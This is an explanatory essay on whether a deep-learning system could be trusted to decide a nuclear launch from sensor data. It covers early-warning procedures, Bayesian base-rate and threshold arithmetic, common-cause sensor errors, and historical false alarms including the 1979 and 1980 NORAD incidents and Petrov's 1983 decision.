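# Whether a deep-learning system could be trusted to make a nuclear launch decision from data alone

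## What is a launch decision, and where could a learned system enter it?

The United States, Russia and increasingly China watch for nuclear attack with early-warning systems, which include the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect missile launches and report whether an attack is under way. A launch decision is a leader's choice, based on such a report, to fire nuclear weapons in return or hold them back. The reports are sometimes wrong. A false alarm could start the war that the weapons exist to deter. A missed attack could leave a country with fewer weapons to retaliate with, and perhaps nobody able to order their use.

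Suppose sensors report incoming missiles that will hit in fifteen minutes. The only judgement available in that time is the output of a deep-learning system, a program that gets its behaviour by adjusting many numerical parameters to fit examples rather than from hand-written rules. The output reads "attack, 98%". Whether that is enough to justify a launch depends partly on the program and partly on the procedure around it, which is easier to describe.

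### From the first signal to the president

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used unclassified sources to reconstruct the steps leading to an American launch decision. Satellites detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile, and radars detect the missile in flight. Both kinds of sensor produce false reports, so the procedure depends on whether a second kind reports the same thing.

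When one sensor system detects a possible attack, operators investigate the signal in a Missile Display Conference. If they trace it to something harmless, the process ends. If another sensor system corroborates it, officers convene a Threat Assessment Conference. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command responsible for warning, then declares either low or high confidence that an attack is under way. If confidence is high, officers brief the president and the secretary of defense in a Missile Attack Conference. Only the president has the authority to order a launch.

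The steps after a decision to fire are quick. According to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), the president proves his identity with codes from a card that he keeps on or near him and picks from prepared strike options. The Pentagon's command centre then sends an encrypted order to the crews. Bombers can still turn back after that, but nobody can recall or disable a land-based missile in flight.

Published accounts differ on how strict the two-sensor rule is. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) that the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat. Hays thinks that a report from the main infrared warning satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. The two statements may concern different stages, since a single signal opens the first conference in Barrett and colleagues' account.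 Still, an outsider can't tell exactly how much corroboration a faulty sensor's warning would need before it reached the president.

### The minutes available, and the choice to wait

The time available for a launch decision depends on where the missile starts. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for missiles from a submarine. The president has less time than that to decide. Barrett and colleagues define the decision time as running from when the evidence is strong enough to count as a warning of attack to the last moment when an order could still go out before the incoming warheads disrupt a coordinated response. They put it at up to half an hour for a land-based missile, in an optimistic case, and at effectively zero for one from a submarine. Half an hour is also the top of Hays's range for the whole warning, so a more ordinary land-based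 case must leave much less.

This time limit matters most to a state that plans to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons on sensor reports of an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The aim is to launch missiles before the attack destroys them or cuts the communications that carry the order. Riding out an attack means waiting until it has landed before deciding whether to retaliate. This relies on weapons that survive, especially those on submarines at sea. A leader who waits loses almost nothing if the alarm is false, because no warheads arrive, but in a real attack may lose the land-based missiles, the communications and their own life.

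Authors use the phrase "launch under attack" to mean different things. Barrett and colleagues use it for a stricter form of launching before impact, which requires reports from both satellites and radars, whereas launch on warning requires a report from either. A president who launches under attack in this sense is still relying wholly on remote sensors. Hays uses the phrase to mean holding fire until the first nuclear weapons have detonated on American or allied territory.

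Even after an explosion, leaders may not know who caused it. Barrett and colleagues' model includes a scenario in which leaders mistake a terrorist bomb for the start of an attack by the other nuclear power.

American officials deliberately keep their intentions vague to make a surprise attack harder to plan. Hays reports that US plans contain elements of launching on warning, waiting for detonations and riding out an attack. In their model, Barrett and colleagues assume that both the United States and Russia require warnings from two types of sensor in calm periods but only one in a crisis. If that is right, the standard of evidence drops just when leaders are most ready to believe an attack is happening. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that analysts dispute when, and even whether, either country has adopted these postures.

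### Detecting, assessing, deciding

A learned system could do three quite different jobs in this sequence.

A learned system could detect launches. It would receive an infrared flare or a radar track and have to distinguish a missile from a sunlit cloud, a satellite or a piece of debris. Whether the object was a missile is a physical fact that someone can usually establish afterwards.

A learned system could assess a possible attack and advise on the response. When several tracks appear, the officers in the conference need to know whether they amount to an attack, who launched it, what it will hit and how sure anyone can be. The system might supply the confidence level that now comes from NORAD, or go further and rank the president's options. These judgments depend on what another government intends as well as on physical facts.

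A learned system could also make the launch decision itself, meaning that its output sends the launch order without a human choice in between. A standing rule to launch whenever the system's score exceeds a fixed threshold would have this effect, even if doctrine never said that the machine decides and its designers had labelled the program advisory.

### How a learned system turns data into an alarm

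In older warning software, an engineer writes rules describing what a launch looks like, such as heat above a certain level moving along a certain kind of path, and the program checks each signal against them. In deep learning, the engineer instead supplies thousands or millions of recorded signals, each with a label such as "missile" or "not a missile". The program passes each signal through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce a score between 0 and 1. A training procedure compares the score with the label and adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers used in that arithmetic, to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the scores closely match the labels on these examples, though no one has written down what the program should look for.

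To turn a score into an alarm, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a missile. Any choice trades false alarms against missed launches. In an invented test with 100 real launches and 1,000 harmless events, a program with a threshold of 0.5 might miss 1 launch and raise 40 false alarms. With a threshold of 0.95, it might raise only 2 false alarms but miss 10 launches. Unlike moving the threshold, better training can reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

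A score of 0.9 also does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of a missile. Calibration is how closely a program's stated confidence matches actual frequency. If a program is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the events it scores at 0.9 turn out to be missiles. Many networks rank events well but give confidence figures that are much too high. Checking calibration requires many events whose true cause is known.

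These measurements hold only for inputs like the ones in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it receives in use, such as a new type of missile, a replacement satellite with a different camera, or sunlight at an angle not found in any recording. Accuracy can fall sharply after such a change while the scores stay as high as before.

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) points out that nuclear planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning they can follow, predict and verify. It associates these qualities with deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input. A trained neural network with frozen parameters can be just as repeatable. But an engineer can't work out how it will respond to an untried signal by reading its several million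 parameters, as they could by reading a rule.

### What is publicly known about AI in nuclear command

Accounts of how much AI is already in these systems differ partly because people use the word differently. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had called it highly likely that cutting-edge AI was already being integrated. Mishra and Reiner say that missile early warning already relies on AI, by which they mean rule-based software that identifies launches and passes them to human operators for validation. Their claim is compatible with Shanahan's if he means newer, learned systems.

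The real disagreement is between Shanahan and Saltini's group, and the evidence for the bolder view is thin. It consists largely of public statements by US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and of agreements that let government researchers test models from OpenAI and Anthropic on nuclear questions. Those are language models, deep-learning systems that are trained on text, answer questions and give reasons in words. Testing one at a weapons laboratory is very different from connecting it to a warning centre. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred part of their picture because so much of the subject is secret.

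The American record on detection is the fullest. Automated processing of radar returns goes back to the warning network the United States designed in the 1950s, and by the 1970s US satellites relied on automated recognition of missile exhaust. Learned components are starting to appear alongside these older systems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI for picking out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings, according to Hays. At NORAD, a tool called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, which operators previously had to assemble from separate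 systems. These examples don't establish that a deep network is now part of the warning chain that would alert the president.

Assessment is also partly automatic already. Saltini and colleagues list threat-assessment algorithms that characterise an incoming raid, and software at NORAD and Strategic Command that lays out options and their consequences. When sensors report a launch, programs calculate the trajectory, the likely point of impact and the time left. Agahi reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. If it works, this software would go further than the existing programs and perform assessment in the full sense. Hays, writing in January 2026, found no explicit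 US policy decision to place AI at the critical decision points of nuclear command.

A learned system could also influence a launch without anyone making such a decision. Shanahan worries less about the launch order than about intelligence analysis, conventional weapons networks and office use of language models, all of which affect what leaders believe during a crisis. The president could act on an assessment without knowing it came from a machine.

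There is no public evidence that a learned system has launch authority in the United States, Russia or China. American policy has been to keep a human in the loop, and the main statement of that policy is the Pentagon's 2022 review of its nuclear posture. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, notes that the Trump administration issued no such review in 2025, so the commitment's standing is unclear, although nobody has explicitly revoked it.

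China publishes much less. In a November 2025 white paper, its government listed strategic early warning and rapid response among the capabilities of the nuclear force it is building, but gave no detail about the software. Technical and press reports add a little detail. A state missile manufacturer began work as early as 2015 on using deep learning to detect targets and on combining data from several radars. The air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on predicting the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on their way to the target. Both projects concern detection and tracking. Saalman notes that it is often impossible to establish AI's exact role in such systems from open sources.

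There is even less information about Russia. Hays forecasts that it will bring increasingly sophisticated AI into nuclear command. Barrett and colleagues had to assume that Russian warning procedures work roughly like American ones. Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership, but its design predates modern deep learning.

Because of secrecy, all these statements may understate the use of AI. A lack of public evidence for some use is only weak evidence that it does not exist. The Pentagon classifies even the rules by which it certifies nuclear command systems, so an outsider can't check what requirements a learned component would have to meet before it went into service.

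### What "data alone" leaves out

A decision from data alone uses only sensor data and what the system learned beforehand. People in the warning conferences can draw on more than that.

Agahi separates detecting a launch, which AI may do well, from determining whether the launch is a threat, which requires understanding the political and military situation. The same radar track is more likely to be an attack after a month of mobilisation than in a quiet week. Shanahan claims that machines cannot replicate contextual understanding, causal reasoning or moral judgement, but the argument doesn't need such a sweeping claim about all future machines. Even a very capable reasoner with only infrared and radar data would not know that the two governments had reached an agreement that morning. Engineers could add diplomatic cables and news reports to the inputs, which would give the system some of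 the context but make it depend on whoever chose and wrote the documents.

Crews also know things about their own equipment. They may have heard that a satellite is new and unreliable, as a Soviet officer had in 1983, or that technicians are working on a computer down the hall. Part of this knowledge could go into a learned system. Agahi describes the use of AI to spot odd patterns in sensor readings that point to a fault rather than a missile. But a fault that nobody has recorded before has no known pattern to match, and the fact that would explain it may exist only in a maintenance log or in somebody's memory.

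A leader in doubt can ask the other side directly, over the communications link Washington and Moscow have had since 1963, or order another look from a different sensor. A program that only converts incoming signals into a score does neither. The reply from the other capital might be a lie, though, and with a submarine-launched missile there may be no time to wait for an answer.

The last omission is how bad it would be to fire at a country that had not attacked, compared with failing to fire before real warheads land. Unlike the other omissions, this one can't be fixed with another sensor or document. Recordings of past launches can help estimate how likely an attack is, but not how to weigh these two errors. Two governments could therefore use the same network, trained on the same recordings, and set different thresholds for launching. A government that most fears an accidental war will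 set a high threshold and accept some missed attacks, while one that most fears losing its missiles on the ground will set a low one.

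## How accurate must a warning be before it justifies a launch?

If real attacks are rare enough, a detector can classify 99.9% of harmless events correctly and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Judging an alarm requires calculating the probability that it signals a real attack, and how high that probability must be to justify a launch, given the harm that would result from launching on a false alarm or failing to launch during a real attack.

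### From an alarm to a probability

The first calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in odds, where a 1 in 5 chance becomes odds of 1 to 4:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds of attack before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The odds before the alarm come from the base rate, which is the probability of an attack without considering the alarm. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the alarm is during an attack than without one. If a sensor raises the alarm in 99% of real attacks and 0.1% of harmless events, its likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990.

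Engineers can estimate the likelihood ratio by testing the sensor on events with known causes, but they can't estimate the base rate this way because it depends on how likely another government is to attack.

A deep-learning system's score can be misleading when real attacks are much rarer in use than in its training data. Suppose engineers train a network on recordings of which half are attacks, and its scores are well calibrated on that mixture. A score of 98% then means odds of 49 to 1. Because the odds in the training data were even, the likelihood ratio is also 49. If only one signal in 130,000 is a real attack when the network is in use, the same score means odds of 49 to 130,000, or about 1 chance in 2,700. The network is still working as trained, but its designers set a base rate of one half when they picked the recordings, perhaps without thinking of it as a choice. The score is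 easy to correct once somebody supplies a better base rate.

### How sure a leader would have to be

In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) looked for the policy that best balanced mistaken launches against missed attacks. The thesis gave no formula for finding that policy, but decision theory has a simple one.

Let p be the probability of attack after the alarm. Let L_false be the loss from launching on a false alarm, and L_miss the loss from not launching during a real attack. Each is an extra loss, measured against the right choice in the same situation. Launching has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_false, and holding back has an expected loss of p × L_miss. Launching is the better choice only if

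p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If a mistaken launch and a missed attack are equally bad, the threshold for launching is a 50% probability that the attack is real. If a mistaken launch is ten times worse, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, and if it is a hundred times worse, the threshold is about 99%. A leader who thought a missed attack three times worse than a mistaken launch would launch at any probability above 25%.

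L_false is enormous because a mistaken launch starts a nuclear war and invites retaliation against the country that fired. L_miss is easier to overstate, because in a real attack the warheads are already on their way and most of the destruction will happen whatever the leader does. L_miss should include only the losses that an early launch would have prevented, mainly the loss of the ability to retaliate with land-based missiles and the command system if the attack destroys them.

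Surviving submarines reduce L_miss, the loss from failing to launch during a real attack. If a leader considers losing all power to retaliate as bad as starting a war by mistake (L_false), the threshold is 50%. If submarines would preserve nine-tenths of the value of retaliating, L_miss falls to a tenth of L_false and the threshold rises to 91%. The threshold is lower for a state with no submarines and a few exposed missiles.

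How much would survive is disputed. Science for Peace's *No Launch on Warning*, a statement by a campaigning group, points out that seawater shields submarines from the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, which can disable electronics over a wide area. It adds that crews could launch the remaining land-based missiles within about a minute of the first detonation. A 1987 study by Carter, summarised in *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018), likewise concluded that enough of the American forces and command system would survive for massive retaliation, even if it came late. The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System* relates the opposing argument that nobody could be certain of this, since an attack might paralyse the command system, and that retaliation would be much less effective even if it did not. This argument is a good reason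 to keep L_miss above zero, but it doesn't show that the loss is anywhere near as large as the loss from an accidental war.

Another objection is that a country known to wait out an attack before retaliating might tempt an enemy to try one. That would raise the base rate of attack without changing the loss from a missed one. Science for Peace answers that the attacker would have to be sure of destroying everything that could retaliate, and sure that its opponent had not secretly gone back to launching on warning. This answer is persuasive as long as submarines remain hard to find. The group also estimates that giving up launch on warning would remove about 90% of the risk of a US-Russian nuclear war, but gives no calculation.

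The formula compares only launching and not launching, but a president with ten minutes left can also wait. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* describes an intelligence analyst's choice in the same way, as raising the alert now or waiting until more is known. Waiting does little harm while there is still time to act, and it may allow a radar report to confirm or rule out the attack. The threshold matters most at the last moment when the president could still order a launch.

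### What a single alarm is worth

The most quoted count of American warnings is 20,784 false indications of missile attack from 1977 through 1984, of which more than 5% were serious enough to need a second look. Phillips and Starr (2004) credit the count to the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, in a note to *Let's Go No-LOW*, their article against launch on warning. Five per cent of the total is about 130 serious indications a year.

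Most of the 20,784 were very probably routine missile displays, which NORAD did not regard as false alarms. Marsh published NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983: 17,796 routine missile displays, 999 conferences to evaluate a possible threat, and 6 threat assessment conferences. The 999 make up 5.3% of the displays and evaluations together, so these figures and the 20,784 very probably come from the same records. Some of the 20,784 may have been real launches, such as Soviet missile tests, since NORAD logged every launch it detected.

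The count of serious indications is better supported. Marsh's total of 999 averages 143 a year, close to the 130, although the yearly figure rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. She attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet testing and a change in the rules for calling a conference.

The 130 serious indications a year can be used in an example whose other numbers are all invented. Assume that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that a sensor checking each serious indication confirms 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 0.1% of everything else. Over a thousand years there would be, on average, one real attack and 130,000 harmless indications, and the sensor would raise an alarm for 130 of the harmless ones. When it raises an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is therefore about 1 in 130, or 0.8%.

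Even so, the hypothetical sensor is better than NORAD's record. In Marsh's figures, 6 of the 999 possible threats led to a threat assessment conference, a rate of 0.6%, compared with the 0.1% assumed here. After those conferences, though, a warning still had to pass further checks before reaching the president.

If a second sensor of the same quality makes errors independently of the first, its alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 again. When both sensors raise the alarm, the chance of attack rises from 0.8% to about 88%. This is why the United States insists on corroboration, but 88% is still below the 91% a leader would need if a mistaken launch were ten times worse than a missed attack.

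On these assumptions, a threshold of 91% means odds of 10 to 1. Starting from odds of 1 to 130,000, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 1.3 million to reach that threshold. A single system that catches 99% of attacks could therefore raise a false alarm on at most about one in 1.3 million harmless indications. At 130 indications a year, it would take ten thousand years to observe that many, so no operating record could demonstrate such a rate.

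### One fault behind two alarms

The 88% figure assumes that the two sensors' false alarms are independent. A common-cause error violates this assumption because one fault or event makes several supposedly independent sensors or models wrong together. Suppose that 1% of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also triggers a false alarm in the second. When the first sensor gives a false alarm, the second now does too about 1.1% of the time, up from 0.1%. The second sensor's likelihood ratio drops from 990 to about 90, and the chance of attack after a double alarm falls from 88% to about 41%.

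Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers* describes two ways a false alarm can get past the requirement for both satellite and radar evidence. A fault can arise outside the sensors, as in 1980, when a defective computer chip at NORAD generated reports of incoming missiles. Both kinds of sensor can also detect a real object that is mistaken for an attack. If the United States launched a long-range missile with a conventional warhead, a Russian satellite could correctly detect its heat and a Russian radar could correctly track it, and the only error would be concluding that it was a nuclear attack. Carter's 1987 study also found that redundant sensors were very unlikely to err at the same time unless they shared a failure mode.

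Marsh shows how much a reassuring result can depend on the assumption that false alarms are independent. She took the six threat assessment conferences as a rate of about one false alarm a year. Under launch on warning, where one type of sensor is enough, the expected wait for an accidental war could then be as short as a year, if the president acted on the first alarm that lasted. Under the stricter policy, a satellite and a radar would both have to give false alarms, the second within 27 minutes of the first, because an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a launch order takes about 3 minutes to carry out. If alarms arrive at random once a year, the probability of this is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or 0.000051, and the expected wait becomes about 19,467 years.

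If 1% of those yearly false alarms had a cause that affected both kinds of sensor, a double false alarm would come about once a century. Marsh's account gives reason to doubt that the two kinds of sensor err independently. In all six cases the sensor sites had no launch on their displays, so the faults arose further along, where data from different sensors are combined. A fault there can produce both a false satellite report and a false radar report. Staff caught these errors by asking the sites what they saw. Her conclusion that the stricter policy leaves a president "virtually assured" of responding correctly is much stronger than the calculation supports.

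Two neural networks that process the same satellite images count as one sensor, so their agreement is not independent confirmation of an attack. Networks that read different sensors may also make the same errors if engineers trained both on the same simulated attacks, because both would learn any mistakes in the simulation.

### The arithmetic of a crisis

An attack is more likely during a crisis, so the same alarm is more likely to be real. The table repeats the example with a base rate 100 times higher, equivalent to 10% a year, for as long as the crisis lasts.

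| Evidence | Chance of attack, calm period | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.8% | 43% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | 41% | 99% |
| Two independent sensors | 88% | 99.9% |

The sensors are the same in both columns. The factor of 100 is a guess about another government's intentions, and other guesses are easy to defend. An adviser who put the chance of attack at one in ten over a 13-day crisis would calculate a 96% chance that a single alarm was real.

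Someone would have to supply this number to an automated launch rule. If designers fix it in peacetime, the system will be using an outdated estimate in a crisis. If an official can revise it as events unfold, changing it from the calm value to the crisis value raises a two-sensor alarm from 41% to 99%, past the 91% threshold. That official would in effect be making much of the launch decision, possibly before any alarm had sounded.

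The crisis column also makes warnings look too reliable, because it assumes that the sensors' error rates stay the same in a crisis. Forces on alert move more and produce more signals to explain, and crews may mistake ordinary faults for hostile acts. Barrett and colleagues cite the nuclear-command specialist Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD worried enough about sabotage to treat an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack.

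Blair also said that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence. Intelligence that tensions were high could therefore combine with one false alarm to produce a high-confidence report of attack. In the example, the probability of an attack given that combination is 43%. Treating the crisis as a second sensor gives it far more weight than a hundredfold rise in the base rate would justify.

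In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled what happens when a crisis leaves too little time to clear up an alarm. They concluded that under launch on warning, a long crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm serious enough to set off a nuclear strike. The danger arises when an alarm is still unexplained at the last moment for a launch order. If investigations take 3.5 minutes on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short ones are common and long ones rare, 42% are still open after 3 minutes but only about 0.3% after 20. An alarm that seems to come from a nearby submarine leaves less time to investigate, so it is far more likely to reach a leader unexplained.

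The 50% refers to alarms, not wars. Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises occur or how often a leader would respond by firing. Marsh had already objected to an earlier model by two of the three researchers because it counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed automatic retaliation whenever an alarm remained unresolved.

Barrett and colleagues tried to fill in the missing steps with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a disaster and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. For a mistaken launch to happen, a false indication has to arise, officers have to pass it up to the American or Russian president, and the president has to decide to fire. They gave each step a range of possible values and drew from those ranges 10,000 times to see the spread of results.

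Some of the ranges are based on data. The false-alarm rates are NORAD's figures from 1977 to 1983, which the researchers assumed had changed little in thirty years and also applied to Russia. They took one crisis in fifty years as most likely, with none and three as the extremes, and assumed a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. The last step, estimating the probability that a leader would launch on a false alarm, is mostly guesswork. They knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response to a warning, in Russia in 1995, and he did not launch. From this case, their method gives an average probability of one in three that a leader would launch on such a false alarm in calm times. They had no cases from a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

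The resulting chance of a mistaken launch by either country averaged 2% a year, with a median of 0.9%, and 90% of the estimates fell between 0.02% and 7%. When the researchers assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%. Under their assumptions, crises take up less than 0.2% of the time but account for about half of the average risk.

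Having more time to investigate an alarm also greatly reduced the risk. The median fell from 0.9% to 0.3% a year if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. Cutting the false-alarm rate helped less than one might expect, because the model treats each past alarm that officers dismissed as evidence that they can dismiss the next one. A history with fewer alarms therefore contains less evidence that the procedure works. This effect is partly an artefact of estimating from so little data, and Barrett and colleagues ask readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any one figure.

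### If nobody knows the base rate

The most important number in this argument, the base rate of deliberate attack, is unknown, and informed people have disagreed sharply about it. Colin Powell, the former secretary of state, thought the real threat came from terrorists because states understood that using nuclear weapons was suicidal, while Robert McNamara, defense secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, considered the risk unacceptable (Hellman, 2020). Lundgren, in *What Are the Odds* (2018), estimated that the probability of nuclear war over 66 years had been greater than 50%, or about 1% a year if spread evenly. But that estimate includes wars that begin by accident, so it can't serve directly as the base rate of deliberate attack.

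The historical record sets only a loose upper limit on the yearly rate of nuclear attack. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an accidental US-Russian nuclear war rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly rates above 8%. By the same method, if the rate has been constant, about 75 years without a nuclear attack on the United States rule out rates above roughly 4%, but any lower rate, down to nearly zero, remains possible. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on the American command system, defines such probabilities as degrees of belief and calls them "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them.

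Even if attacks come at 4% a year, the highest rate consistent with the record, a single alarm from the example's sensor means only a 23% chance of attack. For that alarm to imply the 91% chance needed for a launch, a leader would have to believe that attacks come more than once a year. So in calm times, launching on a single such alarm is unjustified at any believable base rate, unless the leader thinks a missed attack is worse than a mistaken launch.

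Uncertainty about the rate of attack matters more with two sensors. If 1% of false alarms are shared, a double alarm means at least a 91% chance of attack for anyone who puts the rate above about 1.5% a year. A careful person who can't choose between 4% and almost zero might give them equal weight and use the average, 2%. A double alarm would then mean a 93% chance of attack, which is enough to launch. Not knowing the base rate doesn't automatically favour caution, because the high estimates contribute most to the average.

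The share of false alarms with a common cause is just as hard to estimate. If it were 10%, the same double alarm would mean only a 60% chance of attack. The sensors' agreement doesn't help in estimating this share, because a single fault that triggers both sensors makes them agree as closely as a real attack does.

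## What ended the false alarms of the past, and was it in the data?

There is enough evidence about five false alarms between 1978 and 1995 to ask what exposed them. The two American alarms ended because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, which a program connected to those sensors could have checked. The three Soviet and Russian alarms are harder to classify, partly because few documents about them are public.

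### Two simulated attacks

On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited an early-warning radar site in the Soviet Far East. To demonstrate the system, the site's commander ran its operational computer in training mode without telling anyone higher up. The training data simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's in Moscow. The command centre of the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, does not explain why. A phone call to the site might have been enough, since the commander knew the computer was running training data.

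Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's backup command centre falsely showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, crews of land-based missiles received a preliminary warning, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, but the president was not aboard.

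The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. Newspapers had wrongly reported that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that tests could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

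*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House memo, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter on how officers recognised the error. Some sensor data went directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Within sixty seconds, officers there noticed that the NORAD display didn't match that data. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after it began.

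According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, tensions with Moscow were low at the time, so there was some scepticism from the start. That may have helped, but the sensors would probably have exposed the error even if tensions had been high. The display alone would not have; Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell the simulation from a real raid. A network that received only the processed data on the display would very likely have classified it as an attack, especially if it had been trained on similar simulations.

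### A chip that typed 2s

The next American alarm was much less convincing. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The command telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. Even so, within about two minutes of the first display, the command had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

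The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes into the incident, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 submarine missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed. Brown's next report to Carter, the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), traced all this to a device that prepared NORAD's messages for the other command centres. To check the circuits, NORAD constantly sent a message in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed a false missile.

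Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the false alerts for the Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, said that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

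Acting on that conclusion took much longer. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the timeline from declassified records such as *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper. NORAD gave an all-clear 3 minutes after the first false display and assessed the information as false at 15 minutes. The Pentagon still upgraded the call to a threat assessment conference at 24 minutes, which led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. NORAD issued a formal "no" at 29 minutes, and the conference ended at 32 minutes.

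Hart and Goldwater said the upgrade was meant to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, and the takeoff supports him. Three days later, while NORAD was running the same configuration to reproduce the fault, the false missile warnings returned and Strategic Air Command bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD rejected the second alarm in under four minutes, but the crews' alert lasted seventeen minutes.

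### Petrov's decision

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes the count rose to five. The data came from Oko, a satellite warning system that had formally entered service nine months earlier. The officer in charge of its control centre south of Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. He then told the higher command centre that the alarm was false.

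*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what the satellite probably detected. Oko satellites viewed the American missile fields from the side, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and the atmosphere would absorb most reflected sunlight. That night the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were in line. High clouds over the base could then have reflected enough sunlight into the infrared sensor to match the strength of a missile's exhaust. A Soviet commission reportedly blamed software that mishandled the signal in difficult lighting, which fits this explanation.

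Petrov later gave several reasons for his judgement. He expected an American first strike to be massive, and five missiles were too few. The satellite's visual picture, which operators could inspect, did not confirm a launch. The system was new, and its crews knew it produced false alarms. He also did not expect a surprise attack, even though relations were very bad and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month.

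A case study by Chatham House, the London policy institute, adds a reason for Petrov's doubt that would be hard to program. The console gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because he thought the system could not justify that rating under those conditions. He had an engineering background and had spent weeks debugging the main computer.

Some of this evidence was weak. According to Chatham House, bad weather ruled out a visual check; if so, the lack of visual confirmation meant little. Petrov also had no radar confirmation, but the satellites gave about 30 minutes of warning and the radars only about 15, so for the first 15 minutes or so the radars would have shown nothing even in a real attack. He later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. In an interview quoted in Hackaday's *The False Alarm That Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* (2021), he said he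 knew he was right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened.

### Whether he averted a war

NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* gives the usual account, that Petrov's decision may have prevented a nuclear war. Messmer's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) gives much the same account and uses it to warn about AI false positives.

Podvig thinks the danger has been somewhat exaggerated. The alarm appears to have gone automatically up the whole chain to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed. Petrov could not have stopped the alarm. He could only tell his superiors not to believe it. They regularly received alarms from a system they knew was unreliable, and Podvig thinks they would probably have recognised this one as false without him.

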